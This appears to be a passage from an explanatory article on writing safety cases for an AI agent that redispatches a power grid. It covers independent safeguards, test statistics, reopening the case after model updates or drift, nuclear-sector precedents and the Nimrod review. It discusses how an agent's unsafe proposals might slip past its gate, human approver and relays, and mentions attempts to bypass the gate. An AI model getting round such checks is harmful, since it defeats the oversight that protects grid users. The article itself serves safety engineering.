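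Similarly, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, the most demanding integrity level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Layered safeguards avoid part of the problem because each can be tested separately. Nobody could test the whole redispatch system for 500 years, but the calculation requires miss rates of only 5.63% for the gate, 10% for the approver and 1% for protection. Zero misses in 54, 30 and 300 representative tests, respectively, would support those rates. The safety case then depends on these three testable claims and on the claim that the safeguards fail independently.

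The claim that a system's safeguards rarely fail together may be nearly as hard to test as the claim that the whole system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. A utility could count how often its safeguards fail together in service, but joint failures are rare in a good system, so the count would take as many years as testing the whole system. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using different versions of a program improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

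The case for independence therefore has to rest mainly on engineering. The utility can list everything that two safeguards share, such as data, power supplies, software libraries and staff, and remove as many of these as it can. It can then introduce faults on purpose. If an engineer puts a wrong rating into a copy of the database and only the gate makes an error, that is direct evidence of independence. If the operator and the relay settings also rely on the wrong rating, the utility has found the fault that accounts for the last column of the table.

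### When the case has to be reopened

All the evidence in a safety case describes the system at the time of testing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* therefore treats the safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. According to He and Yu, safety cases in practice are usually static documents from the design stage.

ONR's work with the nuclear industry found that both deliberate changes and gradual shifts in data can alter an AI system's behaviour enough to invalidate earlier evidence. Not every change requires a complete revalidation, so ONR recommends a procedure for deciding what each one affects. For the redispatch agent, it might look like this:

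| Event | Claims to re-examine | Possible condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the agent's model | G3 and G4, and the assumed 1 unsafe proposal in 1,000 | Engineers replay recorded situations and review the new proposals |
| A new line or generator enters service | G2, G3 and G5 | The gate's model and the relay settings match the new network |
| Engineers patch the gate | G2 and G3 | The gate passes the full set of tests again, including attempts to bypass it |
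| Predicted flows drift away from measured ones | G3 | Engineers find the cause and correct it |
| The utility wants the agent to open breakers | All of them | The utility completes a new case |

A model update seems at first to change only one number, the rate of unsafe proposals. The gate and the relays are outside the agent, so most of the evidence for them still holds. If the new model makes one unsafe proposal in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the best estimate falls from 890 years to 178, and the utility can decide how to respond.

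But the update may also change which unsafe proposals the agent makes. A more capable model might stop proposing gross overloads and make only subtle mistakes, such as a command that is safe unless a particular rating is wrong. The agent would then make fewer unsafe proposals, but the gate and the operator would miss a larger share of them. The table therefore includes G3 and G4 for a model update, even though the gate and the operator haven't changed.

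Bug fixes need similar care because, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, a fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be. If a gate fails test 29,000 and engineers repair it, they have to show that the repair left everything else unchanged, or start again. They cannot run the last thousand tests and claim 30,000 in total. Starting again is the obvious choice for automated tests that take seconds, but it could take years for approvers, who need 300 planted proposals to support a 1% miss rate.

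If an agent keeps learning while it works, the operator would constantly have to reopen its safety case. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, explains that the operator would have to show that every possible change in the agent's behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. A utility can avoid this problem by requiring a fixed version and advance notice of any replacement in its contract. ONR notes that the plant operator remains legally accountable, although a supplier may take on some of the work.

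Drift is harder to catch because no single event prompts anyone to look. The utility can choose measurements in advance and set the levels at which it will reopen the case. The example assumes 20 unsafe proposals a year, so the gate's log should show about 20 refusals if the gate rarely refuses safe proposals. Chance alone would produce 30 or more in about one year in fifty, so 30 refusals in a year are a good reason to check whether the agent or the network has changed. A fall to five is also worth investigating, because the agent may have improved or the gate may have stopped catching its mistakes.

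Software can take over some of the upkeep of a safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a program that generates part of a GSN diagram for a "safety wrapper", a layer that limits what an AI system can do. People then filled in several parts by hand. Generating diagrams this way would make it easier to notice that one refers to last year's test report, but an engineer still has to judge whether a new report supports the claim.

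### Published cases for AI in the nuclear and energy sectors

Utilities would benefit from a published safety case to copy. The closest examples come from the nuclear industry, but they cover AI that classifies or monitors, not agents that issue commands.

ONR worked on two uses of image-reading AI with regulators and nuclear companies. In the first, the AI looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. A radiographer reviews every image in which it finds a serious defect, but only a sample of those it clears. The target is to detect at least 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence. By the formula above, 29 detections in 29 tests would be enough, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. Even this modest target can be hard to test, because real weld defects are rare.

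The second project covers radioactive waste. In one version, AI identifies items for sorting, with a detection rate of about 80% so far. People who sort by hand, with a radiation check, currently send nothing to the wrong place. That rate alone would be unacceptable for the AI, but a separate radiation detector that uses no AI checks the items it identifies, so the safety argument does not depend on the AI alone.

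ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with existing regulation, though it stresses that this isn't a formal regulatory position. It also says that AI that does one fixed task after supervised training can be easier to validate than multi-purpose generative AI. Judging whether an agent's redispatch was the right response to a changing network is much harder than looking at an X-ray to see whether the AI was right.

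Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators, operators and developers in an international project wrote a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they concluded that an AI system's ability to explain its output is not enough for uses that strongly affect safety, and that independent layers of protection remain the foundation. They recommended further work on standards for testing AI and on ways to manage the remaining risk.

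Researchers commissioned by ONR concluded that nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure the AI itself where its failure would have significant consequences. They were more optimistic about combining AI with conventional technology, as the redispatch case does. There appears to be no published safety case for an AI agent that controls a water system or redispatches a real grid, so the first utilities to write one will have to work out much of it themselves.

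### Whether safety cases only justify decisions already made

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

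The Nimrod Review found that the people involved generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork for a conclusion they had already reached. Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that 30 years without a particular type of accident gives, on its own, only even odds of another 30 years without one, and ageing makes the odds worse. Haddon-Cave (2017) later listed other faults of military safety cases, which he said resulted in "paper safety". They included excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only the process.

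The same could easily happen with an agent. Suppose a utility runs one in an advisory role for six months, announces the expected savings, signs a contract for automatic control, and only then asks an engineer for a safety case. Everyone involved would expect the engineer to conclude that automatic control is safe.

In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson made the more general criticism that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it could affect a careful and honest author as much as a cynical one. Sujan (2016) cites Leveson among those who found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators. In *Safety Cases*, a review of the research, it was still an open question which methods could produce such evidence. Support for safety cases therefore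 rests largely on reasoning and professional experience.

Supporters reply that these are faults of bad safety cases, and that good practice can correct them. One remedy is independent challenge, in which someone with no stake in the project reviews the case. This wasn't enough by itself for the Nimrod, which had QinetiQ as an independent adviser. The Review criticised QinetiQ for supporting the case without having read the reports it was supposed to check. A reviewer needs time, technical knowledge and the power to stop the project, as well as a separate employer.

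Another remedy is to make doubts part of the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a method, Assurance 2.0, in which writers search for these doubts, called defeaters, record them, and either resolve each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The current version of GSN lets writers draw counter-arguments in the same diagram as the claims they attack, and SCSC particularly recommends reviewing a case through this sort of debate. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the safety case a "Risk Case" so that writers would begin by asking what could go wrong.

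In the redispatch case, "one wrong rating misleads the gate, the operator and the relay" would appear next to G5 as a defeater. An engineer could resolve it by setting the relays from a separate survey. Until she does, the manager who approves the agent can see that the doubt is open. Showing open doubts is better than listing only supporting evidence, but a team that wants approval could still fill the diagram with weak objections and refute them all.

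A safety case is more useful as a guide for the people who run the equipment than as an archived record. The British government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended returning safety cases to their original purpose, as documents for the companies that are legally responsible for safety. For a control room, this could mean a single page listing the AI agent's limits, the assumptions behind them, and the events that require operators to switch the agent off.

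Utilities can also test the review by having an engineer secretly put ten errors into a draft, such as an outdated rating or a test report for the wrong version of the gate. If the reviewers find only three, their approval of the rest means little. Before testing begins, the utility can write down which results would stop the project. For the redispatch agent, one of these could be evidence that shared faults disable protection in more than 0.8% of the cases that reach it. The agent would then stay in an advisory role until engineers had separated the safeguards, even if the company had already announced savings.
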